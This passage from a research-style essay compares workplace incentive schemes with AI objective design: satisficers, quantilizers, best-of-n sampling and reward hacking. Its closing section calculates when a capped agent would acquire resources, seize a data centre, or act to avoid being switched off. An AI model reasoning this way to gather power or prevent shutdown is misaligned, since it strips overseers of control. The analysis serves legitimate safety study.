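Later evidence suggests the shorter cycle is a partial remedy at best. Arkes and Cunha (2014), in *Workplace goals and output quality*, examined everyone who joined the Navy between fiscal years 1998 and 2010, when stations and recruiters had monthly goals for the number of recruits. Recruit quality fell significantly towards the end of the month. This is the two-task problem again, since the goals were for numbers and recruiters who were running out of time had a reason to accept weaker candidates.

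*The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports a field experiment that gave salespeople daily quotas. Weak performers gave up less often in the last days of the month, since a bad start no longer put the target out of reach. Strong performers gave up more often early in the month. The sales force sold more cheap items, which customers returned less often, but fewer high-margin products, and this hurt the firm's profits.

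The effects are visible in company accounts. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that, beyond ordinary seasonal variation, manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also varied over the fiscal year. Oyer considers the results consistent with contracts in which salespeople's and executives' pay depends nonlinearly on the year's total. Researchers cannot tell from firm-level sales whether people worked harder in the last months or only persuaded customers to buy sooner. Managers also have other reasons to want a good year-end.

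Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, looked more closely at individual decisions, using data from a leading seller of business software. Its salespeople earned an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as they sold more within a quarter. This schedule had no single lump-sum bonus, but it steepened in a similar way.

A commission rate that rises at a threshold can tempt a salesperson to discount a deal to close it sooner. Suppose a saleswoman earns 2% on the first $1 million of a quarter's sales and 10% on everything above it. If she has already sold $1 million, closing a $500,000 deal now earns her $50,000. If the customer signs early next quarter, before she has sold anything else, she earns $10,000. She would therefore be willing to offer a 20% discount for a signature today, since she would still earn $40,000, but the firm would lose $100,000 in revenue.

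Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the firm 6–8% of its revenue. The estimate comes from only one firm, and the scheme may have motivated enough extra selling to make up for the loss.

Managers with their own targets may also interfere with other people's. In the draft *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (2013), Benson used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers close to a personal quota. Such a manager has an added reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's quota, presumably because even a few extra sales help the manager's own total. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13–15% of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers.

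Firms often do the opposite and raise a target once somebody beats it. Economists call the result the ratchet effect. Suppose the help desk worker has an easy day and could close 40 tickets without strain. Closing 40 would earn him the same bonus of 10 as closing 30. But if the firm then raised the target to 40 for good, he would lose his gain of 5 on every ordinary day, because reaching 40 would cost him 12 in effort. So he stops at 30, and the firm never learns that he could have closed 40.

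### Which of these habits a machine would share

Recruiters worked less hard after winning a prize because finding recruits is hard work. If an AI agent has no such aversion to effort, a threshold objective gives it no reason either to stop at the threshold or to continue past it.

A machine whose objective is a step function would gamble when it fell behind, as a person would, and nothing else in its objective would discourage it. An agent that only requires an expected score of 30 has no such incentive, because a fair gamble leaves the expected score unchanged. But it would accept the reckless plan P as readily as Q.

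The worker held tickets back because he wanted the bonus without the strain. A machine that can reach the level every day gains nothing by holding results back, so it would shift them between periods only if the level was sometimes out of reach. If designers raise the level after every success, the machine may also hide what it can do to keep the level from rising, which is known as the ratchet effect. It has a reason to do this only if a higher level would be harder to reach and its objective adds up rewards over many days, rather than covering only the current day.

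Accelerating commissions and threshold bonuses can be worth their drawbacks because people need a reason to work harder. A machine that pursues only its score needs no such incentive, so its designer would instead use a threshold to stop rewarding extreme results. Whether this works depends on how the machine chooses among the actions that meet the threshold.

### Aspiration-based agents

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) make use of the choice an ordinary satisficer leaves open among options that are good enough. The designer names several measured quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single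 score or assumes that more of any of them is better.

The method requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. It also assumes that the agent can never return to an earlier state. Before acting, the program looks for reference policies, which are rules that tell the agent what to do in each state. It needs one more policy than there are quantities, and the policies' expected totals must surround a point in the aspiration set.

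At each step the agent picks one action by any criterion the designer likes, then picks counterbalancing actions that would push the totals in other directions. It chooses among these actions by lottery, giving the first one the highest probability that keeps the expected totals within the aspiration set. After acting, it updates what it still has to achieve. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its aspiration in expectation, provided the aspiration set overlaps the region that the reference policies surround.

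Suppose the help desk agent's aspiration is an expected total of exactly 30 tickets, and it uses A to offset C or D.

| Free choice | Lottery | Expected tickets | Expected value to the firm | Standard deviation of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B always | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | C 50%, A 50% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| D | D 2.1%, A 97.9% | 30 | −1.25 | 69 |

A two-sided target improves on "at least 30". An ordinary satisficer may choose D every day, but an agent with a two-sided target can choose it on only about one day in 48, because choosing it more often would raise the average above 30. That is still far too often for the firm, which would do better with a flat wage and careful work.

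The freely chosen action therefore still matters a great deal, and Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria for choosing it. One is to prefer actions that keep the variance of the totals low, which would favour B at this desk. Another is to stay close to a default policy learned from people, using KL divergence to measure how far the agent departs from it.

A third criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. The measure is zero if the agent can bring about only one course of events, and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it can choose among eight different endings. An agent that prefers lower values would avoid states from which a malfunction could lead to many different outcomes.

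Dima and colleagues advise against fully minimizing any of these measures, because full optimization causes the trouble. They suggest turning the measures into probabilities, so that the agent usually but not always picks the actions that do well on them. This is consistent with their advice, but D would still have a small probability of being picked unless another constraint excluded it.

The method also lets the designer limit the chance of particular events. She could require an average of 30 closed tickets and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass closure. But she would have to anticipate mass closures and be able to detect them reliably. Requiring low variance would not stop a machine from closing exactly 30 tickets every day without reading them.

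An instruction to achieve at least a given total is a special case, in which the agent starts out as a satisficer. The algorithm often narrows the range of acceptable totals as it runs, and the top of the range may fall below the highest achievable total. From then on, the agent avoids maximizing in situations where an ordinary satisficer could still maximize.

Dima and colleagues describe experiments on the method's speed. In small random environments, the number of attempts needed to find the reference policies seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. So far, only arguments support the safety criteria. They think it is feasible to extend the method to settings where the agent has to learn how the world works, and they report encouraging early results for a single quantity.

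### Learning to reach a level

An agent that does not know in advance how good its options are has to try them, and a satisficing agent can stop when it finds one that is good enough. Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which each option gives rewards at an unknown rate. They usually measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

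Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a simple rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. The agent always picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials spent on the option) × (its average reward − *S*)

where *S* is the level the agent is trying to reach. Suppose one option has had 90 of 100 trials and averages 0.5, and another has had 10 trials and averages 0.4. If *S* is 0.45, the values are 0.045 and −0.005, and the agent stays with the familiar option. If *S* is 0.6, they are −0.09 and −0.02, and it tries the less familiar one, although that has done worse so far. The agent is thus loyal when something meets its standard and adventurous when nothing does.

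The rule works much like Simon's search. At the help desk with *S* at 29, an untried action has a value of zero, so the agent stays with the first action it finds that beats 29. If it tries A and then B, it stays with B, but if it tries D first, it closes tickets unread from then on.

Shinriki and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent cannot reach the level. They simulated eight options, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The rule did well when *S* was between the two best success rates, a case in which an earlier proof guarantees that its regret stays finite. When *S* was 1.0, which no option could reach, the agent never stopped exploring and its regret grew linearly.

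Under the formula, every trial of an option that falls short of *S* lowers that option's value relative to the others, so the agent keeps rotating among them. In the long run, each option's share of trials is proportional to 1/(*S* − average reward). With *S* at 1 and success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the shares are 59%, 29% and 12%, so the agent keeps choosing the worst option about one time in eight. A related rule, Softsatisficing, uses these same proportions as its choice probabilities, so the two rules performed almost identically in the test.

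For the help desk, an impossible level is harmful as well as wasteful. With *S* at 600, the same formula would have the machine choose D, closing tickets unread, on about 66% of days, because D comes closest to that level. A human given an impossible target would probably give up or complain instead.

In the simulations, lowering the level in response to the evidence reduced regret. The adjusted rule sets the level slightly above the best average seen so far, with a margin that shrinks as it becomes clearer that the other options are worse. Simon expected people to lower their standards in a similar way. Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of finite regret does not cover this version.

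The adjustment has another drawback if satisficing is meant to limit the agent. Once the margin is gone, only the best option meets the level, so the agent has become a maximizer. At the help desk, it would choose D. The adjustment makes sense if the score is right and the level was a poor guess, but it is harmful if the level was there to protect against a faulty score.

Most work on these rules treats satisficing as a way to learn quickly. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, built a neural-network version for cases where the best action depends on the circumstances. It had lower regret than the competing algorithms on an artificial dataset and on sensor data from the space shuttle. But regret counts every shortfall from the best possible result as a loss, so low regret is little evidence of whether an agent would stop once its result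 was good enough.

### Language models and bounded targets

A user can ask a language model to meet a bounded target, such as closing 30 tickets and then stopping. The BioBlue benchmark (2025) tests whether models keep to such targets over many steps. In some of its simulated tasks, the model has to hold a quantity near a set value, so too much is as bad as too little. Models often managed this for a while and then began to push the quantity up without limit. They usually did not recover, and having to balance several goals made the problem worse.

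The same models had kept to the target earlier in the run, so they evidently understood it. They may have drifted because a long record of similar actions encourages a model to repeat and exaggerate them. The tasks are simple text simulations, and developers have since replaced the models involved, so the result is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens now.

The coffee trade simulated by Sugiura and colleagues shows a different weakness of bounded targets. The revenue target did not prevent circular sales, because these fake sales counted towards it as much as real ones.

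## Quantilization and its nearest counterparts in employment

A satisficer at the help desk may close tickets unread every day, because its rule ignores how unusual that is. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a design that accounts for this. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing, although a quantilizer has no target score.

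A *q*-quantilizer needs a score, a base distribution and a number *q* between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Starting from the top, take actions until their combined base probability reaches *q*. If the last action would push the total past *q*, take only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Choose one of these actions at random, giving each a chance equal to the probability taken, divided by *q*.

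At *q* = 1 the agent copies the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have some base probability. At the help desk with *q* = 0.1, the top 10% of the base probability consists of 0.1% from D and 9.9% from C. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 1% chance of D and a 99% chance of C.

| *q* | A | B | C | D | Expected tickets | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
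| 1 | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 26.46 | 24.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 32.92 | 29.92 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 86 | −64 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 | −1,000 |

The best setting of *q* is 0.5, and below about 0.07 the machine is worth less to the firm than the staff it copies. The ticket count rises with each lower *q* in the table, so a manager who saw only that count would keep lowering *q*.

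Still, the quantilizer has a wide range of useful settings, whereas the KL penalty on the same ticket count had none. For any *q* down to 0.1, the quantilizer raises C and D by the same factor, however many tickets D closes. The manager also does not need to know where honest work ends, which she had to know to set a cap.

### The bound on hidden cost

The hidden cost of an action, *c*(*a*), is the amount by which its score exceeds its value to the principal. It is zero for A, B and C, and 1,500 for D. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of an action and *P*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. The quantilizer never takes more than γ(*a*) of an action's probability before dividing by *q*, so

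*P*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

The staff's expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 1,500 = 1.5 a day, so the bound at *q* = 0.1 is 1.5 / 0.1 = 15. The quantilizer's actual hidden cost, 1% of 1,500, equals this bound because all the hidden cost comes from the highest-scoring action.

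Under the bound, the manager can count on value equal to the expected score minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the staff's average hidden cost. If she knows that *k* is 1.5, she can work out the whole last column of the table without knowing which action is harmful. Finding *k* is harder, because if she audits 200 days of staff work, there is an 82% chance that none of them will include D. In that case, she would estimate *k* as zero and, using the formula, choose the smallest *q* available.

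The second step of the proof requires costs to be zero or more, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Suppose each careful day earns the firm 3 in customer loyalty, which the ticket count doesn't measure. The staff work carefully half the time, so this hidden benefit averages 1.5 a day and cancels the hidden cost of D. The average hidden cost is then zero, so the bound would imply that it stays at zero or below for any *q*. But a quantilizer at 0.1 never works carefully, so it loses the benefit and incurs ten times the average hidden cost of D.

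A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible while guaranteeing that expected hidden cost stays within 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. To guarantee this, the designer cannot let any action become more than 1/*q* times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, because all the hidden cost might lie in that one action. She gets the highest expected score within these limits by raising the probability of the highest-scoring action to its limit, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one, which is what quantilization does. A designer who knew that D was the harmful action could ban it and get 40 a day from C.

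Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the guarantee to scores that can also miss benefits. If no action has a hidden benefit above a limit *h*, a guarantee still holds, but it is lower by *h*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With the loyalty benefit of 3 (*h* = 3), *k* is zero and the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 is 44.6 − 27 = 17.6, well below the true value of 29.6.

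If hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer with *q* below 1 has no guarantee. For example, the staff might discover dangerous software faults only on careful days. A quantilizer that never has a careful day would never discover one, and the loss could be any size. Copying the staff exactly keeps whatever good they do by accident. Carey also considered the case where hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not. The best guarantee then comes from either copying or maximizing, not from a quantilizer between the two.

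### Where the base distribution comes from

MIRI concedes that the method depends heavily on the base distribution. Random motor commands would be a very poor choice for a household robot, since nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, and *q* would have to be very small to get any useful work. Records of people steering the robot are far better, because much of what those people do is already competent and reasonably safe.

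Human behaviour may not be a safe enough baseline for a quantilizer. If the help desk staff closed tickets unread on 2% of days instead of 0.1%, and did expert work on 8%, copying them would be worth 5.2 a day. A quantilizer at 0.5 would reduce that to −9.6, and no setting below 1 would improve on copying. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with penalties for departing from a reference policy. If both the reference and the proxy are poor, a strong penalty keeps the system's work poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

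A language model trained on human writing is a convenient source of plausible actions. But it also assigns some probability to actions no careful person would take, such as those of fictional villains, and a small *q* can make these much more likely. Training a quantilizer directly is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. A developer can instead draw many answers from a model, score them and pick at random from the best fraction.

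What counts as unusual also changes. A common objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximizer, since maximizing is one way to reach a target. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. It probably was bizarre when Taylor wrote, but many office workers now hand tasks to AI agents every day. A base distribution built from their records would protect less against such delegation than one built from 2015 records.

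### Many decisions in a row

At *q* = 0.1, the help desk machine has a 1% chance of choosing D on any given day. Over 100 independent days, its chance of choosing D at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The staff's chance over the same period is about 10%.

This is tolerable here if each day's harm adds to the total. The expected value is still 29.6 a day, since the gains from C outweigh one expected day of D. It would not be tolerable if a single day of D could bankrupt the firm.

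A more serious problem arises when individually harmless decisions combine to cause harm. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options that people choose equally often, with *q* = 0.5 each time. The agent can double the probability of one option at each choice, making it certain. Over 20 choices, it can therefore be certain to produce a particular sequence that people would produce about once in a million attempts. A bound on each decision gives almost no protection against harm that depends on the whole sequence.

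The designer could instead have the agent quantilize whole plans, drawing complete 100-day plans from the staff's habits and choosing among the top tenth by total tickets. No plan could be more than ten times as likely as it is under the staff's habits. This works badly at the help desk. About 9.5% of the staff's 100-day plans contain at least one D, and the extra tickets put nearly all of these plans in the top tenth, so the agent has a 95% chance of choosing D at least once. On the other days it works much like the staff, so the average value is only about 15.8 a day, less than it would be if the agent copied the staff.

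Quantilal control takes a middle course. It models the work as a series of states, such as a long queue or an angry customer, and assumes that each state carries its own unknown penalty. The agent maximizes its score minus a term that grows with the largest ratio, across all states, of how often it visits a state to how often the reference policy does. This extends the original worst-case argument to long tasks, and an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But the method assumes that penalties add up across states, so it misses harm that depends only on the order of the states, unless each state's description includes the relevant history.

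### A limit measured in bits

Another objection is that quantilization adds nothing to an older idea, which is to restrict how much a powerful maximizer can communicate. In a long list of actions drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/*q* belongs to the top fraction *q*, so a maximizer can usually specify a suitable action by giving its position on the list. That takes roughly log₂(1/*q*) bits, or 3.3 bits at *q* = 0.1 and 10 bits at *q* = 0.001. A quantilizer is therefore about as capable as a maximizer that can output only that many bits. According to this objection, researchers who distrust a powerful system with a narrow output channel should distrust a quantilizer too.

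The equivalence is roughly right, but the risk depends on what is in the list. Ten bits may be enough to pick out something dangerous from a list of arbitrary computer programs, but if the list contains 1,000 days of ordinary staff work, the maximizer can only choose which day to repeat. The objection is therefore strong against a quantilizer with an arbitrary base distribution and much weaker against one based on people's habits. It also assumes that the maximizer affects the world only through its output, and not while choosing an item.

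### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using small neural networks that learned from recordings of people. In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive a car over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded how far to the right the car was. In Hopper, the goal was for a one-legged robot to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and Carey added a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

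Systems trained to maximize the proxy failed in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which imitated only the recordings with the best proxy scores, did better than the maximizers in each.

The abstract reports that quantilization beat the baselines, but the comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than a system that imitated all the recordings, but those with larger *q* did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, although in theory it should have done better in pinball, where hidden reward could never be positive.

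One possible reason is the shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% was about 38 recordings for Hopper and only four for pinball, which is too few for a network to imitate much. The experiments are also from 2019 and provide little evidence about systems that start from a capable language model.

### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers now often use a simpler method related to quantilization, called best-of-*n*. The system draws *n* answers from a base model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the answer's base probability. Taylor's bound therefore applies with 1/*q* replaced by *n*.

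| *n* | Chance of D, best of *n* | Expected value, best of *n* | Expected value, quantilizer at *q* = 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −59.0 | −64.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −617.6 | −1,000 |

For small *n*, the quantilizer is better because best-of-*n* sometimes draws nothing better than A or B. For large *n*, best-of-*n* loses less because it may not draw D. Neither method is safe in the bottom rows of the table.

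*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) explains why developers may not notice the decline. The chosen answer matches or beats a fresh answer from the base model on the proxy score with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 91% for ten samples and 99% for a hundred, while the shortfall in true quality can grow roughly with the square root of *n*. The win rate of a private variant of the method levels off below 100%, and its overestimate of quality stays finite if the score's errors follow a bell curve.

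*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calculates the exact effect of best-of-*n* sampling in an example with five possible outputs, up to 4,096 samples. As the number of samples grows, true reward under one flawed proxy rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while under the other it falls from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point a hacking threshold, and its method finds that point exactly in a toy problem where the true reward is known. It also considers a version of best-of-*n* that draws the number of samples at random.

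The same problem occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers also tested a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, as a quantilizer does.

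In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tried best-of-*n* on two simulated robot arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. The candidates were noisy copies of an action from a policy that imitates demonstrations. Without selection, the arm scored 755 and 878 respectively. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, selecting among 16 or more candidates lowered the scores to 530 and 375. With a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every number of candidates. The safe number of candidates therefore depends on the quality of the scorer.

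### Chi-squared penalties

Another way to stay near a base distribution γ is to penalize the chi-squared divergence from it. If *r*(*a*) = *P*(*a*)/γ(*a*) is the factor by which an action becomes more or less likely, the divergence χ² is the average of (*r* − 1)² under γ. For a *q*-quantilizer, it equals 1/*q* − 1 if the cutoff for the top *q* fraction falls exactly between two actions.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its cut-off by the same factor. In the optimal solution with a chi-squared penalty, the factor instead rises linearly with the score above the cut-off. With a KL penalty, it rises exponentially.

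Bakshi and Bose prove that if the score's error has standard deviation σ across the base distribution, the true gain from any new way of choosing differs from the apparent gain by at most σ√χ². Unlike Taylor's bound, this bound allows for hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, and it grows more slowly as *q* shrinks. But a rare disaster makes σ large. At the help desk σ is 47, so at *q* = 0.1 the bound allows a gap of 142, while the actual gap is 13.5.

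They also prove that the chi-squared rule, set to the right strength, gives the best guarantee when the designer knows only σ. The rule can guarantee a gain only if the score correlates positively with true value across the actions under consideration. At the help desk, tickets match value on 999 days in 1,000, but the correlation is about −0.8 because the one exception is so extreme. A chi-squared penalty therefore makes the firm worse off at every strength. The quantilizer can still help because it ignores how far D's score exceeds the others.

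Bakshi and Bose tested these ideas on robot planners that compare 256 imagined plans at each step, using a scorer trained on human or simulated judgements. One scorer agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back from its training, but when the planner optimized hard for its score, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The policy that only imitated demonstrations opened it every time. At a fixed strength, the chi-squared rule clearly improved on the standard method in only one of five settings.

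It worked better when the researchers first checked how well the scorer ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and used the result to decide how hard to optimize. This was the safest remedy they tried, but on the drawer and plate tasks it achieved only 86–94% of the imitating policy's return. For most of these checks the researchers used the true ranking, which a working robot would not have. When the person who had trained the scorer also ranked the pairs, the check could miss mistakes that the person and the scorer shared.

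*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to perform as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that is still correlated with the proxy. It estimates the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the reference policy using a second network trained to distinguish their behaviour.

Penalties of this kind cannot always separate improvement from cheating, because a policy that does the job much better may differ from ordinary behaviour as much as one that cheats. In four small grid worlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the proxy. In one world, no weight did so in any of ten runs, with either KL or chi-squared penalties. In another,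 every run had a suitable weight under one way of choosing actions, but only about half did under a second way.

### Customary practice and discretion

No pay schedule based on the score will make a self-interested worker quantilize. If he prefers one action, he takes it every day, so he will choose at random only among actions he likes equally. To get the mixture for *q* = 0.5, the firm would have to set pay so that he likes B, C and D exactly equally, after accounting for effort and other burdens, and then ask him to draw lots in the right proportions.

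Custom gives firms something similar to quantilization. A new employee learns how colleagues handle complaints and uses her judgement to choose among the accepted ways. Courts sometimes judge professionals by custom too. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts have generally not found a doctor negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Custom serves as the base distribution, and the doctor uses his judgement to pick the better options from it.

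But a professional chooses deliberately among those options rather than at random. At the help desk she could choose C every day, which is worth 40 to the firm and beats any quantilizer. A machine could apparently do the same if its designer banned every action with a base frequency below 1% and told it to maximize among the rest.

This works only because the example sorts all possible days into four kinds. In reality no two days are identical, so every exact sequence of keystrokes is extremely rare, and a ban on rare actions would rule out everything. If the designer groups the sequences into kinds, a maximizer may find the worst sequence that still counts as brisk work. Carey proves a version of this point, showing that when actions form a continuum, a rule that always picks a single action has no limit on its possible hidden loss. A quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over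 many actions. A conscientious employee has less need to do so, because she can tell that closing tickets unread doesn't count as brisk work.

### Keeping the pay formula secret

Some employers do use randomness, but in how they set pay. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who has two tasks and knows which he finds easier, while the principal does not. If she pays equally for both under a published formula, he may do only the easier one. She can instead choose between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and not tell him which applies until he has finished.

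An agent who dislikes risk then protects himself by working on both tasks. Suppose he has eight hours, a coin toss decides which task's hours count, and his satisfaction is the square root of his pay. Spending all eight hours on one task gives an average satisfaction of ½ × √8 ≈ 1.4, while an even split gives √4 = 2.

Ederer and his co-authors find that secrecy leads the agent to balance his effort more evenly but exposes him to more risk for the effort he makes. Secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when the principal needs both tasks done and the agent only slightly prefers one of them. Both tasks must also be measurable, so secrecy would not have helped the homeowner who could not measure her contractor's care.

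A machine that maximizes expected reward is risk-neutral. In the coin-toss example, every division of the eight hours has the same expected reward of 4, so the machine gains nothing by splitting its time. Hiding the formula affects its choices only through the average of the possible rewards, unless the designer also makes the reward flatten out as the score rises.

A cap can provide this. Suppose a coin toss decides each evening whether the help desk machine earns 1 per closed ticket or 1 per customer who confirms that the problem is solved. Without a cap, D earns 500 or nothing, an average of 250, which beats the 40 that C earns either way. With a cap of 40, D averages 20, so the machine chooses C. The firm could get the same result by counting confirmed solutions every day, but the coin toss halves the cost of checking, much as a random audit reduces it.

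### Why worst-case reasoning can favour linear pay

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, also asks what a principal can guarantee in the worst case, but concludes that pay should be linear in output. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions and suspects there are others. She observes output, which is what she values, and cannot pay the agent less than zero. The agent is risk-neutral.

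Suppose she knows only that the help desk worker can produce 40 at a personal cost of 12, and offers him a share α of whatever he produces. He can secure 40α − 12 for himself, so he will choose something else only if it leaves him at least as well off. His expected pay must therefore be at least 40α − 12 whatever he does. Since his pay is a fixed share of output, the principal receives at least

(1 − α)/α × (40α − 12)

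Her guarantee is highest, at 8.2, when α is √(12/40), or about 0.55. Carroll proves that, under very general conditions, no other form of contract guarantees more. With a threshold bonus, for example, the agent might know a way to collect the bonus that leaves the principal with very little. A linear contract prevents this because he cannot gain from an action she does not know about unless she gains in proportion.

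The proof assumes that the principal pays for what she values. If she instead pays 0.55 per closed ticket, a worker with no scruples closes 500 without reading them and collects 275. The firm loses that 275 plus the 1,000 in damage, although the formula guarantees it at least 8.2.

Carroll's principal is unsure which actions exist but can trust her measure of output. Taylor's designer has a base distribution that covers every action the agent may take, but she does not know which actions have hidden costs. The difference matters if somebody discovers a way to close 80 tickets properly in a day. Carroll's contract gives the worker a reason to use the new method and gives the firm its share. A quantilizer will never use the method unless the base distribution already gives it some probability.

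## Whether limited objectives remove the pursuit of power

A machine whose reward stops rising at 40 tickets a day might still seek a second data centre to make sure it reaches 40. Instrumental power means resources, options or influence that an agent seeks because they help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal can require a lot of it if the agent wants to be sure of success.

### The certainty argument

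Suppose the help desk machine does expert work and would earn its full cap of 40, except for a 1% chance that its server breaks down before it closes any tickets. Its expected reward is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. Backup servers that cut the chance to 0.01% raise this to 39.996, a gain of 0.396. The machine's objective subtracts nothing for the effort of getting the servers, so it takes them. A person with the same capped pay would gain the same amount, but she would do without the servers if the forms and meetings needed to get them bothered her by more than 0.396.

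In general form, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected capped score.
2. It is never completely sure of reaching the cap.
3. Further resources or control would make it slightly surer.
4. Getting them costs nothing that the objective counts, and does not put the score at greater risk.

The agent keeps acquiring more for as long as all four conditions hold. None of them requires a strange or hostile goal. But concluding that the agent is a danger to people also requires a claim about how much it would take, and from whom.

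In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) mentions a machine with a bounded reward for making paperclips that obsessively counts the ones it already has. The count could always be wrong, so counting again always adds a little certainty. But the benefit of each further precaution shrinks quickly. In the next table, for example, each further set of backup servers cuts the chance of a breakdown by another factor of 100, so each set removes much less risk than the one before.

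| Sets of backup servers | Chance of breakdown | Expected capped score | Gain from the last set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39.6 | – |
| 1 | 0.01% | 39.996 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 39.99996 | 0.00396 |
| 3 | 0.000001% | 39.9999996 | 0.0000396 |

If the designer subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each set, the machine would stop at two. Such penalties need care, since a small penalty for reading tickets made cheating the way to reach the cap with the smallest penalty.

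The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because taking control is often risky. Suppose the machine could seize the firm's whole data centre and so rule out breakdowns, but with a 2% chance that the staff notice and switch it off. Its expected reward would be 0.98 × 40 = 39.2, less than its current 39.6, so it would leave the data centre alone. A machine with no cap, closing 500 tickets unread, might be able to close 5,000 with the extra computers. Seizing the data centre would raise its expected reward from 0.99 × 500 = 495 to 0.98 × 5,000 = 4,900, so it would do so. One of Armstrong's readers similarly argued that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition, so a satisficer might do better with modest requests.

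The cap therefore helps a great deal when the agent is already likely to succeed, but less when people threaten its success. If there is a 5% chance that the firm will switch the machine off before it starts work, and control of the data centre would prevent this, waiting is worth at most 38, while seizing control is still worth 39.2.

The period the objective covers also matters. Over a single day, the machine can gain at most 0.4 from extra resources, however many it acquires. If it adds up its capped rewards over the next 1,000 days, it would lose up to 40,000 by being switched off permanently on the first morning. Removing a 1% chance of that full loss is worth 400, or ten full days' reward. A person's calculation changes in the same way. If getting the backup servers is a one-off nuisance as bad for her as losing 5, the benefit outweighs it after 13 days.

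### Capping the expected score instead

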